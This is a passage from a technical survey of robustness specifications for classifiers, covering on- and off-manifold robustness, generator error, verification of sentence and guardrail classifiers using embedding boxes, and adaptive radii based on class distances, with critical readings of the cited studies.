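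That assumption is about the data, but the worst loss in a ball does not depend on how probable each point is. Suppose a network has a loss of 0 everywhere on the manifold, but one image in the ball is off the manifold at a squared feature distance of 1 and has a loss of 10. For any λ above 10, the penalty exceeds the loss, so the training attack does not select this image. This part of the objective is then 0, while the worst loss in the ball is still 10, however large λ is. The bound can hold only if attackers also rarely choose such inputs. The paper's abstract restricts the claim to high-density regions, which are the only regions the assumption covers.

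The method may still be useful for training. Xian and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack, which can produce off-manifold inputs, and report better robustness than earlier methods, including on the rare classes. This supports penalising distance from the manifold during training, but not leaving off-manifold inputs out of the specification, since the tests included them.

For Tibo and colleagues, the choice between off-manifold and on-manifold robustness depends on the purpose. Their framework scores a classifier by how often its label stays the same after a random change to the input. The altered input comes uniformly from the epsilon-ball in the off-manifold version, and from the data distribution restricted to that ball in the on-manifold version. They consider the off-manifold version more relevant to malicious attacks and large shifts in the data. The on-manifold version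 may be enough when the same kinds of input become more or less common, for example because people collect them differently.

The two versions test almost entirely different inputs. If the data lie exactly on a manifold of lower dimension, the manifold has zero volume, and a uniformly random change moves a point off it with probability 1. A high score on one version is therefore no evidence about the other without a further assumption about the classifier.

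The two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about who chooses the altered input. Cordeiro and colleagues argue for restricting specifications to the manifold, but they assume normal operation, where the environment supplies the inputs. An attacker, however, can add speckle that no camera would produce, and people will still recognise the object. The true label is then clear, so the specification can require it. An image that looks like pure static has no correct label, so the sensible requirement is low confidence or a refusal to answer.

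*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* separates the probability of the original input from the probability of the altered image, which this dispute tends to merge. It defines φ(x) as the smallest budget with which a permitted change can carry a real input x to the decision boundary. The vulnerable mass at budget δ is the probability that a real input has φ(x) ≤ δ. Rare inputs therefore add little to this quantity, but the path from an input to the boundary may pass through any part of the input space, and the result doesn't depend on how improbable the altered image is.

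For the line with 100 stretches, the vulnerable mass is 0% for budgets below 0.05 and 100% for budgets of about 0.051 or more. If the specification allows only perpendicular changes, the vulnerable mass stays at 1% until the budget reaches 1. Vulnerability measured on the manifold therefore depends heavily on whether the permitted paths can leave the manifold, and in which directions.

In the same theory, whether a particular attack succeeds is a separate question, because an attack follows local information, such as the gradient, and may take a roundabout path. The budget it needs is at most φ(x) times a factor that grows as the path becomes less efficient. In the simplest case, if every step reduces the remaining distance to the boundary by at least half the step's length, the attack needs at most twice the smallest possible budget. An attack that fails at budget δ may just be inefficient,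 so its failure does not show that the vulnerable mass is small. The theory provides no algorithm for finding φ(x) on a real network.

### How far a network's confident regions extend

How much a specification misses by covering only the manifold depends on how the network behaves elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that a network confidently assigns to a class by starting from random static, following the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and stopping once it passed 90%. From these samples, they estimated that the set of such images has about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of one class.

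These figures come from different measures. The 3,060 is a participation ratio, which equals m when the images vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others. The 20 comes from comparing each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. These distances become almost equal in high dimensions. With too few samples, this method underestimates the dimension. The gap is large on either measure.

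| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confident region, ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident region, most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 or more |

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise because the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, so any photograph of a dog must be close to it. In a simple model, two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each direction missing from a randomly placed region adds about 1/6 to the squared distance between it and a random image. A region with 20 of the 3,072 dimensions is missing 3,052, which add about 509 to the squared distance, compared with 2 for a region that is missing only 12.

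If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have confident regions of lower dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71%, it was between 80 and 140 for horses, dogs and deer, and some samples of these classes were recognisable.

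Part of this correlation may come from the sampling method. A tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network classify static as a cat with high confidence, so the samples stay close to the original static, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. A robust network requires a much larger change, which gives the samples more in common. The method would therefore tend to find lower dimensions for robust networks even if it revealed little else about the shape of their regions. The short distances are a firmer result. They were slightly shorter for searches that started from natural images than for those that started from static, so the confident regions also lie close to real photographs.

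If a network's confidence varies continuously, every point in a confident region has a small ball around it that also lies in the region, so the region has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. A classifier that is right throughout the tube around a class must have such a region. Robustness therefore cannot require the region to shrink to 20 dimensions, only that it extend a short way in the other directions. Salvatore and colleagues call low dimension a likely prerequisite for robustness, but a correlation across 18 networks cannot show whether low dimension causes robustness or results from it.

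The pattern also appears in larger images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. The result was similar for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The images it matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in over 135,000 directions, as did those it matched with a string of random letters.

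Nearly all these images lie off the manifold. A network could therefore pass every on-manifold test and still confidently label static, and a specification limited to the manifold would not count this as a fault. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that considering only off-manifold images would miss the errors that Stutz and colleagues found among ordinary letters.

### What generator error does to a guarantee

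Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier assigns label y to every image G(z + ζ) with ‖ζ‖ ≤ η. The proof covers only the generator's outputs, which for FONTS are the real inputs. With a learned generator, a real photograph x differs from its nearest reproduction G(z) by some reconstruction error, so the proof may not apply even to x.

A generator can go wrong by leaving images out. If it never learned to draw a 7 with a crossbar, a classifier can mislabel every such 7 without violating the specification. Balls around training examples leave similar gaps, but a missing style of handwriting may be harder to notice.

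A generator can also produce images that do not belong to its class. If the generator for 7s sometimes draws a clear 9, the specification requires the label 7 for a 9 and is incorrect. If the generators for 7s and 9s can both draw the same ambiguous image from permitted codes, the specification requires two labels for that image and is contradictory. The 2-epsilon rule cannot detect either problem because it compares pixel distances between training examples.

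A single generator for all classes of handwritten digits unavoidably produces some images that nobody would write. Its output changes continuously with its input code, so moving from the code of a 3 to that of a 5 produces a continuous series of images between the two digits. Unrealistic images also appear within one class if its real images fall into separate groups, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

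The generator's training objective also matters. Xian and colleagues describe a generator that minimises the average squared distance between its output for a random code and the features of a random image of the class. If the code and the image are independent, the best such generator ignores the code and always returns the class's average features. The "manifold" is then a single point, and the penalty measures distance from that average. To avoid this, the training procedure must match codes to particular images.

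A result by Tibo and colleagues shows how some of these errors add up when changes are random. Suppose that a classifier is 95% accurate on real images, that its label survives 98% of random changes to the code, and that the true label survives 97% of them. Its accuracy on the altered images is then at least

95% − 2% − 3% = 90%.

The last 3% comes from the generator, and estimating it requires human judges. The bound also applies to an average over random changes, whereas an attacker would look for the 3% of codes that change the true label or the 2% that fool the classifier.

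A worst-case guarantee for generated images extends to real ones only if the classifier also keeps its label across the reconstruction error. If every real image of a class lies within a pixel-space distance r of some verified output G(z + ζ), proving that the label stays the same throughout a ball of radius r around each of those outputs is enough. In the earlier Lipschitz example, the label does not change within a distance of 0.175, so the guarantee extends to real images only if the generator reproduces them at least that closely. The engineer must still assume label invariance in these balls and show that the generator comes within r of images not yet collected.

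## Sentence classifiers, where few points near a sentence are sentences

An image generator turns every code into an image, so people can look at what a region of codes contains. An embedding model works in the other direction, turning each sentence into a list of numbers called a vector, and almost none of the nearby vectors correspond to sentences. A verifier can still prove that a classifier gives the same label throughout a region of vectors. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, examined how much such a proof guarantees about actual sentences. The team includes several of the researchers who compared the four definitions of robustness.

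### The embedding gap

Developers train sentence embedding models to map sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors. A small classifier then assigns a label to each vector. The verifier checks only this classifier and treats every vector in the region as a possible input.

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of vectors and the set of sentences it should represent. In a simple example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a program encodes "Yes" as 0 and "No" as 1, and a verifier usually checks the whole interval between them, including 0.97, which stands for neither answer. The gap is harder to inspect for sentences because there is no general method for turning vectors back into text, and so no way to list the sentences in a region.

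A small ball around a sentence may contain no other sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between tokens (words or pieces of words) in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The closest two of its 30,522 tokens are 0.030 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, thirty times the radius of 0.001 used for the certificates, so no ball of that radius around a token contains another token.

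A large region may contain sentences of another class. Casadio and colleagues consider a region around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", to which a chatbot should reply that it is a machine. If the region also contains "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", the specification is wrong, because a classifier can meet it only by misclassifying that sentence as a question about the chatbot's identity.

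Off-manifold points also matter less for text than for images, because an attacker who can only type can produce only vectors that correspond to sentences. Mistakes at other vectors are harmless unless the attacker can alter the vectors directly, which is the threat that *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses.

### Questions a chatbot should recognise

The study uses two datasets. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 questions and remarks, half of which call for a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. That half includes 680 ambiguous cases, which the researchers counted as positive to be safe. The medical dataset contains 2,917 questions, of which 1,417 are medical.

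Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a chatbot to catch these questions and give a fixed reply. Missing one could break a disclosure law or lead to dangerous medical advice, while a false alarm is only inconvenient. They therefore verify regions only for the positive class. Every region then has the same required label, so overlapping regions cannot conflict. But a classifier that always answers "yes" would meet every requirement, so developers also have to check accuracy on other questions.

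The classifiers take 30 numbers per sentence as input and have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. After ordinary training, they correctly labelled 93.6% of the identity test questions and 94.5% of the medical ones.

### Fitting a box to rewrites

The researchers rewrite a sentence in several ways and draw a region around the results, instead of choosing a radius. Some programs add typos ("Are you a robt?") or repeat, delete and reorder words. Two language models, Polyjuice and Vicuna, rephrase whole sentences.

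A rewrite has to preserve the true label, but not necessarily the meaning. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" negates the original but still asks about identity, so the researchers kept such rewrites. They left negation out of the medical set because turning "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee" makes the label ambiguous.

Six rewrites and the original give seven vectors. The region is a box that runs, in each coordinate j, from the smallest value among the seven to the largest:

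a_j ≤ v_j ≤ b_j for every j from 1 to 30.

An ℓ∞ ball is a box whose sides all have length 2ε. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all seven vectors, would fit better, but computing it in 30 dimensions takes too much computation. A box is looser because it also contains vectors that take different coordinates from different rewrites.

The researchers tighten the boxes by rotating them. Suppose vectors had two coordinates and the rewrites filled a diagonal strip 1.4 long and 0.1 wide. An upright box around the strip would have an area of about 1.1, but a box aligned with the strip would have an area of 0.14. The researchers use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and they align the boxes with those directions.

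### Verified regions and the rewrites inside them

The table gives results for classifiers with ordinary training. "Verified" is the share of regions in which a verifier proved that the label is always positive. "Rewrites inside" is the share of 144,500 rewritten identity questions, or 11,209 rewritten medical ones, that fall in any region, verified or not. The rewrite boxes use word-level changes for identity questions and Polyjuice for medical ones.

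| Region | Identity, verified | Identity, rewrites inside | Medical, verified | Medical, rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Ball, ε = 0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around rewrites | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

(The figures for the middle two rows come from Marabou, and those for the other two from ERAN, a less precise verifier.)

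Small balls are easy to verify but contain few sentences. At ε = 0.005, the medical balls contain just 10 of the 11,209 rewrites. Larger regions contain more sentences, but they are also more likely to include a vector that the classifier labels differently. A single such vector makes verification fail, even if it doesn't correspond to any sentence.

Boxes around rewrites ease this trade-off. For identity questions, they have about the same average volume as the larger balls, but more of them pass and they contain more rewrites, so the improvement must come from their shape or position. However, the test favours the boxes, because its rewrites come from the same training sentences as those used to build the boxes, and partly from the same rewriting methods. It measures how well the regions cover new typos in known questions, but not how many new questions they would cover.

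Adversarial training inside the boxes raised the share verified to 45.1% for identity questions and 82.2% for medical ones. Casadio and colleagues attribute this to the information about meaning built into the boxes. The evidence is mixed, because training on ordinary balls with ε = 0.05 raised the same figures to 41.9% and 66.2%, so the rewrites made a large difference only for medical questions. Simply adding rewrites to the training data helped little or made verification harder.

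### Rewrites that lose the label

The assumption of label invariance remains, but it now depends on the rewriting method keeping the true label and on the embedding model not placing sentences of another class among the rewrites. Casadio and colleagues state and test both assumptions.

Two people judged 290 pairs of original and rewritten sentences to check the rewriting methods. The table gives the share of rewrites that each person thought had kept the positive label.

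| Rewrites | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, typos and word changes | 88% | 85% |
| Identity, Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical, typos and word changes | 90% | 98% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

Some of the remaining judgements were "unsure", but for Vicuna's identity questions the judges called the label wrong in 20% and 24% of cases. They often disagreed about which rewrites had failed, and their agreement score was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The true label of many of these sentences is uncertain.

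Even a modest error rate matters, because a classifier that correctly labels a rewrite that has lost the original label will fail verification on the box containing it. In a later experiment that combined all the rewriting methods, Vicuna produced an average of 3.6 rewrites per identity question. If 20% of these had lost the label, independently of one another, about 55% of the boxes would contain at least one.

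The researchers tried to remove bad rewrites automatically with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They discarded every rewrite whose similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. But this filter depends on the embedding model, which may also be unreliable. The filter kept 67% of Vicuna's identity rewrites when it used the smallest model, which has 22 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and 82% when it used one with 2.7 billion.

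*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) gives another reason for caution about similarity thresholds. On a different task, deciding whether a statement is part of what a sentence asserts, average cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 whether or not the statement belonged, so a threshold of 0.6 would not have separated the two groups.

### Sentences of the other class

To test the embedding model as well, Casadio and colleagues introduce embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the other class. They search the verified regions for rewrites of negative sentences. The table gives the results of the experiment that used all the rewriting methods.

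| Embedding model and training | Identity, verified | Identity, rewrites in verified regions | Identity, regions with an error | Medical, verified | Medical, rewrites in verified regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million parameters, ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1 of 3,400 | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| 22 million, robust | 15.9% | 19.0% | 1 of 3,400 | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| 22 million, robust and filtered | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 of 3,400 | 73.5% | 70.6% |
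| 2.7 billion, robust and filtered | 11.6% | 13.5% | 1 of 3,400 | 24.9% | 25.5% |

None of the 989 medical regions had an error. The identity errors involved sentences such as "You a chump", a rewrite of "Are you a chump?" The researchers conclude that embedding errors exist but do not seem severe.

That conclusion is too optimistic for three reasons. The simplest is that the reported rate of 0.09% uses the wrong denominator. The search covered only verified regions, about 744 in the worst case, so the rate in that case was 0.4%.

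Looking only at verified regions also misses errors in the specification. If a region contains a negative sentence and the classifier labels it correctly, verification fails and the region is not counted. The count therefore includes only errors that the classifier shares with the specification. The study does not report how many negative sentences are in the other 78% of regions.

Finally, the search used only rewrites of sentences that were originally negative. It did not count positive questions that lost their label when Vicuna rephrased them, although the judges' answers suggest that this is the more common problem.

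The coverage figures are weak evidence about unseen sentences, because they appear to have been measured on the same rewrites that the boxes were built from. The experiment used 44,013 identity rewrites, exactly the number generated from the positive training questions. Every unfiltered rewrite lies in its own box by construction, so if these are the same rewrites, the share of them in verified boxes would roughly equal the share of boxes verified, as it does in the table.

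Robust training also produced more false alarms. With the smallest embedding model and filtered rewrites, the classifier caught 98.9% of identity questions, up from 91.3%. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, fell from 95.7% to 85.1%. If the two classes are equally common in the test set, the share of other questions it wrongly diverted rose from about 4% to 17%, and with the 2.7-billion-parameter model that share would be about 58%. A filter that diverts more than half of all unrelated questions would make a chatbot nearly useless, although Casadio and colleagues consider false alarms tolerable.

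### Later work on text

The group turned its method into a benchmark for the annual verification competition in 2024. Kaulen and colleagues report the 2025 results, which include both proofs and counterexamples for the benchmark. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* extends training inside boxes to other requirements that a developer can state with upper and lower limits on the inputs.

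The trade-off remains when the embedding model changes. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) pulls the embeddings of related words together and pushes those of unrelated words apart to make verification easier. It finds that the resulting tighter limits can leave similar words outside the verified region.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) applies rotated boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen messages to language models for harmful content. The boxes enclose the representations of 10,000 toxic prompts in the classifier's last hidden layer. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of that layer's values, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner that a simple formula identifies. Checking a box is therefore exact and fast, even for a model with 8 billion parameters.

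No arrangement of boxes passed for any of the three classifiers tested. Kezins and colleagues call this proof of safety holes. However, some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the threshold for "harmful". Any box that contains such a prompt must fail, so the boxes add little to a list of the prompts the classifier missed.

The boxes also fitted the classes poorly. For the classifier based on GPT-2, a single box contained 83% of new toxic prompts, but only 56% of the prompts inside it were toxic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the box contained only 23% of new toxic prompts. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the larger model spreading harmful prompts widely. The number of dimensions may explain much of the low figure, because a new prompt must fall within the range of the earlier ones in every direction. With 9,900 earlier prompts and 4,096 independent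 directions, only about 44% of new prompts would fall inside the box even if they came from the same distribution.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests the embedding model more directly. A developer lists some edits that preserve a sentence's meaning and others that change it, then computes

(smallest squared distance to a changed version) − (largest squared distance to a preserved version).

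A positive result means that some ball around the sentence contains all the listed edits that preserve its meaning and none of those that change it. Negation counts as a change of meaning in the paper, but a developer checking identity questions would have to list it as harmless, because it doesn't change the label.

A classifier that passes this test may still fail on edits that are not on the lists. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that very few rewrites in a finite set of candidates move a sentence's vector in the direction that most affects the classifier. A failed search for an attack is therefore evidence only about the rewrites tried.

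## Letting the protected region depend on the distance to other classes

A box drawn around a sentence's rewrites is larger when the rewrites vary more. Epsilon-balls around images are all the same size, even if one image is close to another class and another image is far from every other class. Chowdhury and Urner argue that a classifier should keep its label over a longer distance where the classes are farther apart. Such requirements can be defined so that they never require two labels for the same input. They can still be incorrect, because the distance to another class does not show where the true label changes.

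### When one radius is good enough

Chowdhury and Urner first ask when a fixed radius does no harm. They consider two classes and an ideal classifier, which gives every real input its most likely label and every other input the label of the nearest class. The margin rate Φ(r) is the probability that a random input lies within distance r of a point that the ideal classifier labels differently. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the label changes at 0.5, Φ(r) = 2r for radii up to 0.5. If a gap separates the classes, Φ(r) = 0 for radii up to half the gap.

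Chowdhury and Urner prove that if Φ(r) is at most a, any classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk at radius r (the usual score, which keeps the original label throughout the ball) has an ordinary error at most a above the minimum. An input counts against the ideal classifier only if the classifier mislabels it or changes its prediction within distance r of that input, so the ideal classifier's robust risk is at most its ordinary error plus a. The most robust classifier's risk is no higher, and its ordinary error cannot exceed its robust risk. In the example, a developer who chooses the most robust classifier at radius 0.01 therefore loses at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

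If every input has only one possible label, the two classifiers also disagree on at most a share a of the inputs. With noisy labels, they may disagree on far more. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over two upright rectangles of height 2 with a wide gap between them, and the label is "yes" with probability 51% in the upper halves and 49% in the lower halves. The most accurate classifier separates top from bottom and has an error of 49%. A classifier that separates left from right has an error of 50%, but its decision boundary runs through the empty gap. At radius 0.02, the accurate classifier fails on 50.02% of inputs, while the left-right classifier still fails on 50%. The left-right classifier therefore gets the better robustness score, although it disagrees with the accurate one on half of all inputs.

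### A radius that is slightly too large

Even when labels are certain, a small increase in the radius can make an inaccurate classifier optimal for robust risk. Suppose that only two inputs occur, 0 in class A and 1 in class B, and that they are equally likely. Up to a radius of 0.5, the classifier that switches at 0.5 has a robust risk of 0 (the balls here exclude their edges). At any larger radius the balls overlap, so every classifier fails on at least one input and the lowest possible robust risk rises to 1/2. A classifier that always predicts A achieves this risk, although it mislabels half the inputs, while the classifier that switches at 0.5 now fails on both. Chowdhury and Urner conclude that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can disagree on half the probability mass as soon as the radius is slightly too large.

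When the radius is just above 0.5, this disagreement is possible but not inevitable. At radius 0.6, a classifier that switches at 0.6 labels both inputs correctly and has a risk of 1/2. The classifier that always answers "A" has the same risk, so a developer might end up with either. Every classifier with the lowest risk must mislabel one of the inputs only when the radius exceeds 1, because each ball then contains the other input.

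A radius small enough to avoid all this can still be unsatisfactory. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the problem with four equally likely points in the plane:

| | Class A | Class B | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pair | (−1, 0.9) | (−1, 1.1) | 0.2 |
| Right pair | (1, 0.9) | (1, 2) | 1.1 |

The left pair limits the fixed radius to 0.1. A horizontal decision boundary at height 1 meets the requirement at that radius, but it passes only 0.1 above the lower right point, although a boundary could stay 0.55 away from both right points. Raising the radius to 0.55 would prevent this, but the ball around each left point would then contain the other left point, and every classifier with the lowest risk would mislabel one of the four inputs.

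### The adaptive loss and its empirical version

Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive loss counts an input against a classifier if the classifier mislabels it or changes its label anywhere in the largest ball around the input on which the ideal classifier's label is constant. In the four-point example, these balls have radius 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The ideal classifier's adaptive loss always equals its ordinary error, so the loss never ranks a less accurate classifier above it. In the three-bit problem, the true rule has an adaptive risk of 0 and the always-no classifier has a risk of 1/8, so the loss ranks them correctly.

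Nobody knows the ideal classifier for real data, so the empirical version uses distances in the dataset. Let ρ(x) be the distance from a training example x to the nearest example with a different label. For a chosen constant c, the requirement is

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < c × ρ(x).

The empirical adaptive loss is the share of examples at which this fails.

If c is at most 1/2, these requirements never contradict each other. Take two examples x and z with different labels, a distance D apart. Each is a candidate for the other's nearest example of another class, so ρ(x) and ρ(z) are both at most D. If some point p lay in both balls, the triangle inequality would give

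D ≤ ‖x − p‖ + ‖p − z‖ < cρ(x) + cρ(z) ≤ 2cD ≤ D,

which is impossible. The proof works for every norm.

Chowdhury and Urner suggest that larger values of c may also be consistent for some shapes of data, and they train with c = 2/3 in their experiments. But the two closest examples of different classes are always each other's nearest example from another class, so their balls overlap whenever c is above 1/2. The overlap probably did little harm in the experiments because training used only four random points from each ball, and so few points seldom land in the overlap.

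### The nearest-neighbour guarantee

Training on enlarged regions might reduce accuracy, since it assigns labels to points nobody has observed. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, with enough data, this does not happen to a nearest-neighbour classifier. They replace each example with its ball for c = 1/2 and give a new input the label of the closest ball. Inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1, and each has only one possible label. If r is the largest radius with a margin rate of at most a, then

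n ≥ (3√d / r)ᵈ / (a × δ × e)

examples are enough, where e is about 2.718, to bring the ordinary error down to 2a with probability 1 − δ. (The theorem gives a as the limit, but its proof adds up two kinds of error of at most a each.)

The proof divides the space into (3√d/r)ᵈ cells, each with a diameter of r/3. With n examples, the cells that contain no example have a total probability of at most a. If a new input shares its cell with an example and the classifier mislabels it, repeated use of the triangle inequality shows that some example of another class is within r of the input. The input is then within r of the ideal boundary, and the probability of an input being that close is at most a.

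The bound is very loose. For a square with a class boundary down the middle, it requires 4.2 million examples for an error of 10% with 95% confidence. For images of 784 pixels and r = 1, it requires more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The bound guarantees that the enlarged regions do not harm accuracy once there is enough data, but it does not cover robustness. On this basis, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022) argues for the conclusion in its title. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* proves that robustness and accuracy can still conflict for some fixed radii when data is limited.

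Chowdhury and Urner also trained small neural networks on five synthetic shapes, such as circles and sine curves in the plane. On one shape, the adaptive regions reduced the error from 21.2% to 4.0%, compared with 9.5% for the best fixed radius. On the other four, they did about as well as the best fixed radius or better, without a search for that radius.

The evidence from six real datasets is weaker. Training with adaptive regions gave the lowest error on three of them and tied for the lowest on the other three. But the error percentages on the first three are consistent with test sets of 27, 43 and 59 examples, and if those were the sizes, each win was a difference of one example. The method had the lowest adaptive loss on only two of the six datasets. The researchers estimated that loss from ten random points per ball, which is a much weaker test than searching for the worst point.

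### Regions that are not balls

A ball extends the same distance in every direction, even away from all other classes. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) protect a larger region around each input x, consisting of all points nearer to x than to any input of the other class. If the only inputs are 0, in class A, and 1, in class B, the region around 0 contains every number below 0.5, while the ball for c = 1/2 contains only the numbers from −0.5 to 0.5.

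These regions cannot conflict, because a point in both would have to be nearer to x than to z and nearer to z than to x. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their version of the ideal classifier meets the requirement and has the highest possible accuracy. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on a strictly larger region around every input, though one may have larger regions around some inputs.

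Learning such a classifier from data is harder than learning an accurate one. The researchers shrink the regions by keeping only points whose distance to x is less than κ times their distance to the other class, where κ is below 1. For κ = 0.5, the region around 0 in the example runs from −1 to 1/3. They ask which methods become correct throughout these regions, for every κ, as the number of examples n grows.

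Classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest examples succeed exactly when k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n, where n is the number of training examples. For ordinary accuracy, k may grow more slowly than log n, because a few misleading groups of neighbours hardly affect an average. But a robust region fails if even one point in it has a misleading group of neighbours. The number of possible groups increases with n, so each vote must become more reliable.

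Histogram classifiers divide the space into cells and label each cell by a vote among the examples in it. They can fail no matter how much data they have, because some cells lie off the data manifold and never receive an example, which leaves the classifier no basis for labelling them.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two weighted-vote classifiers on data forming overlapping circles, with 20% of the labels flipped. One satisfied the conditions of their theorem, and its robust accuracy approached 80%, the best possible, for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The other violated one condition and, though accurate, became less robust as κ rose. The test used only 20 points in each of three trials. The researchers could run it only because they knew the distribution, and they state that the protected regions cannot be computed in practice.

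### Training and scoring with Voronoi cells

A dataset does allow an approximation, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used in their 2019 work on adversarial training with Voronoi cells. For each training image, the attack moves in the direction that raises the loss and stops before it reaches a point closer to an example of another class than to the original image, so there is no epsilon to choose. The program checks only the ten nearest examples in each other class and ignores examples of the image's own class. The permitted region is therefore roughly Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's region, with sampled examples in place of the whole of each other class.

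On MNIST, the Voronoi network and one trained on balls of ℓ∞ radius 0.3 were about equally robust to attacks of size up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the Voronoi network was still 76.3% accurate and the other only 2.6%. Averaged over a range of attack sizes, they scored 0.81 and 0.67. Training on balls of radius 0.4, and for longer, raised the second score to 0.76, so much of the gain came from training against larger changes. On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on unaltered images. The robustness results come from only two simple gradient attacks, and stronger attacks might have lowered the scores.

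Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, use the cells to measure robustness instead of to train classifiers. Their attacker must stay within ε of an example and closer to it than to any other example. As ε grows, the score covers more of the space without requiring two different labels for the same point. Kim and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier then gets the best possible score on the training data, and that any other classifier with that score must agree with it everywhere except on the borders between cells.

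This is a reason not to use the score with a large ε for photographs. Pixel distance hardly distinguishes the classes of CIFAR-10, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes many mistakes on that dataset. Maximising the score would train a network to make the same mistakes.

The nearest-neighbour classifier also has an adaptive guarantee for new inputs. If the nearest example of the predicted class is at distance h and the nearest example of any other class is at distance m, no change smaller than (m − h)/2 can alter the label. At a training example, h is 0, so this radius is half the distance to the nearest other class, as with c = 1/2. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to distances learned from data by dividing the radius by a bound on how fast the learned distance can change.

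### What the nearest example of another class leaves unknown

All these methods place the class boundary about halfway between examples of different classes. In the earlier number line example, the protected region around 0 extends to 0.5 for c = 1/2, past the true boundary at 0.3. The requirement is therefore incorrect, and the error cannot be detected from the dataset.

The problem is severe for handwritten digits. For c = 1/2, every radius lies between about 0.37 and 0.5, given the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured for MNIST and the maximum possible distance of 1, so the radius hardly adapts. Changes of 0.4 made by hand were enough to give most digits a new true label, so most of the adaptive balls would contain readable digits of another class. For the same reason, the Voronoi network's high score at 0.4 is poor evidence that it classifies digits well.

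On CIFAR-10, the average radius for c = 1/2 would be about 61 brightness steps, far more than the 25 that can mislead people. Since the distances between classes barely change when the labels are assigned at random, the adaptive radius depends far more on how isolated an image is than on its class.

A developer could choose a smaller c. With c at about 0.065, the average radius would be 8 steps, the usual epsilon. But the only reason to prefer 0.065 to 0.5 is a judgement about how much an image can change before people see something else, and choosing a fixed epsilon requires the same judgement.

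Mislabelled examples cause the opposite problem. Suppose class A has examples every 0.1 from 0 to 1, and the nearest example of class B is at 3. With c = 1/2, the ball around 0.4 has a radius of 1.3. If an annotator mislabels the example at 0.5 as B, the radius falls to 0.05. For the SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels, the radius is 0 and the requirement disappears, whereas a fixed radius would at least produce a contradiction that a developer could find. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri avoid the problem in theory by basing their regions on each input's most likely label, but a dataset with one label per image does not show which label is most likely.

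### Adaptive radii in 2025 and 2026

Recent training methods mostly set the radius based on the network's behaviour rather than the distance to other classes. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two earlier examples, MMA and CAT, which choose a radius for each training example because a uniform radius can distort the decision boundary. CAT also softens the labels according to the radius.

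Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, note that researchers disagree about how to treat examples near the decision boundary. Some methods give them more weight in training, while others, including MMA, reduce their weight or radius. To find out which is better, they selected CIFAR-10 images whose predicted class an attack of only 0.8 brightness steps could change. Reducing the training radius for these images from 8 steps to 0.8, or to zero, had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved accuracy. Reducing it for the other images made the network much less robust.

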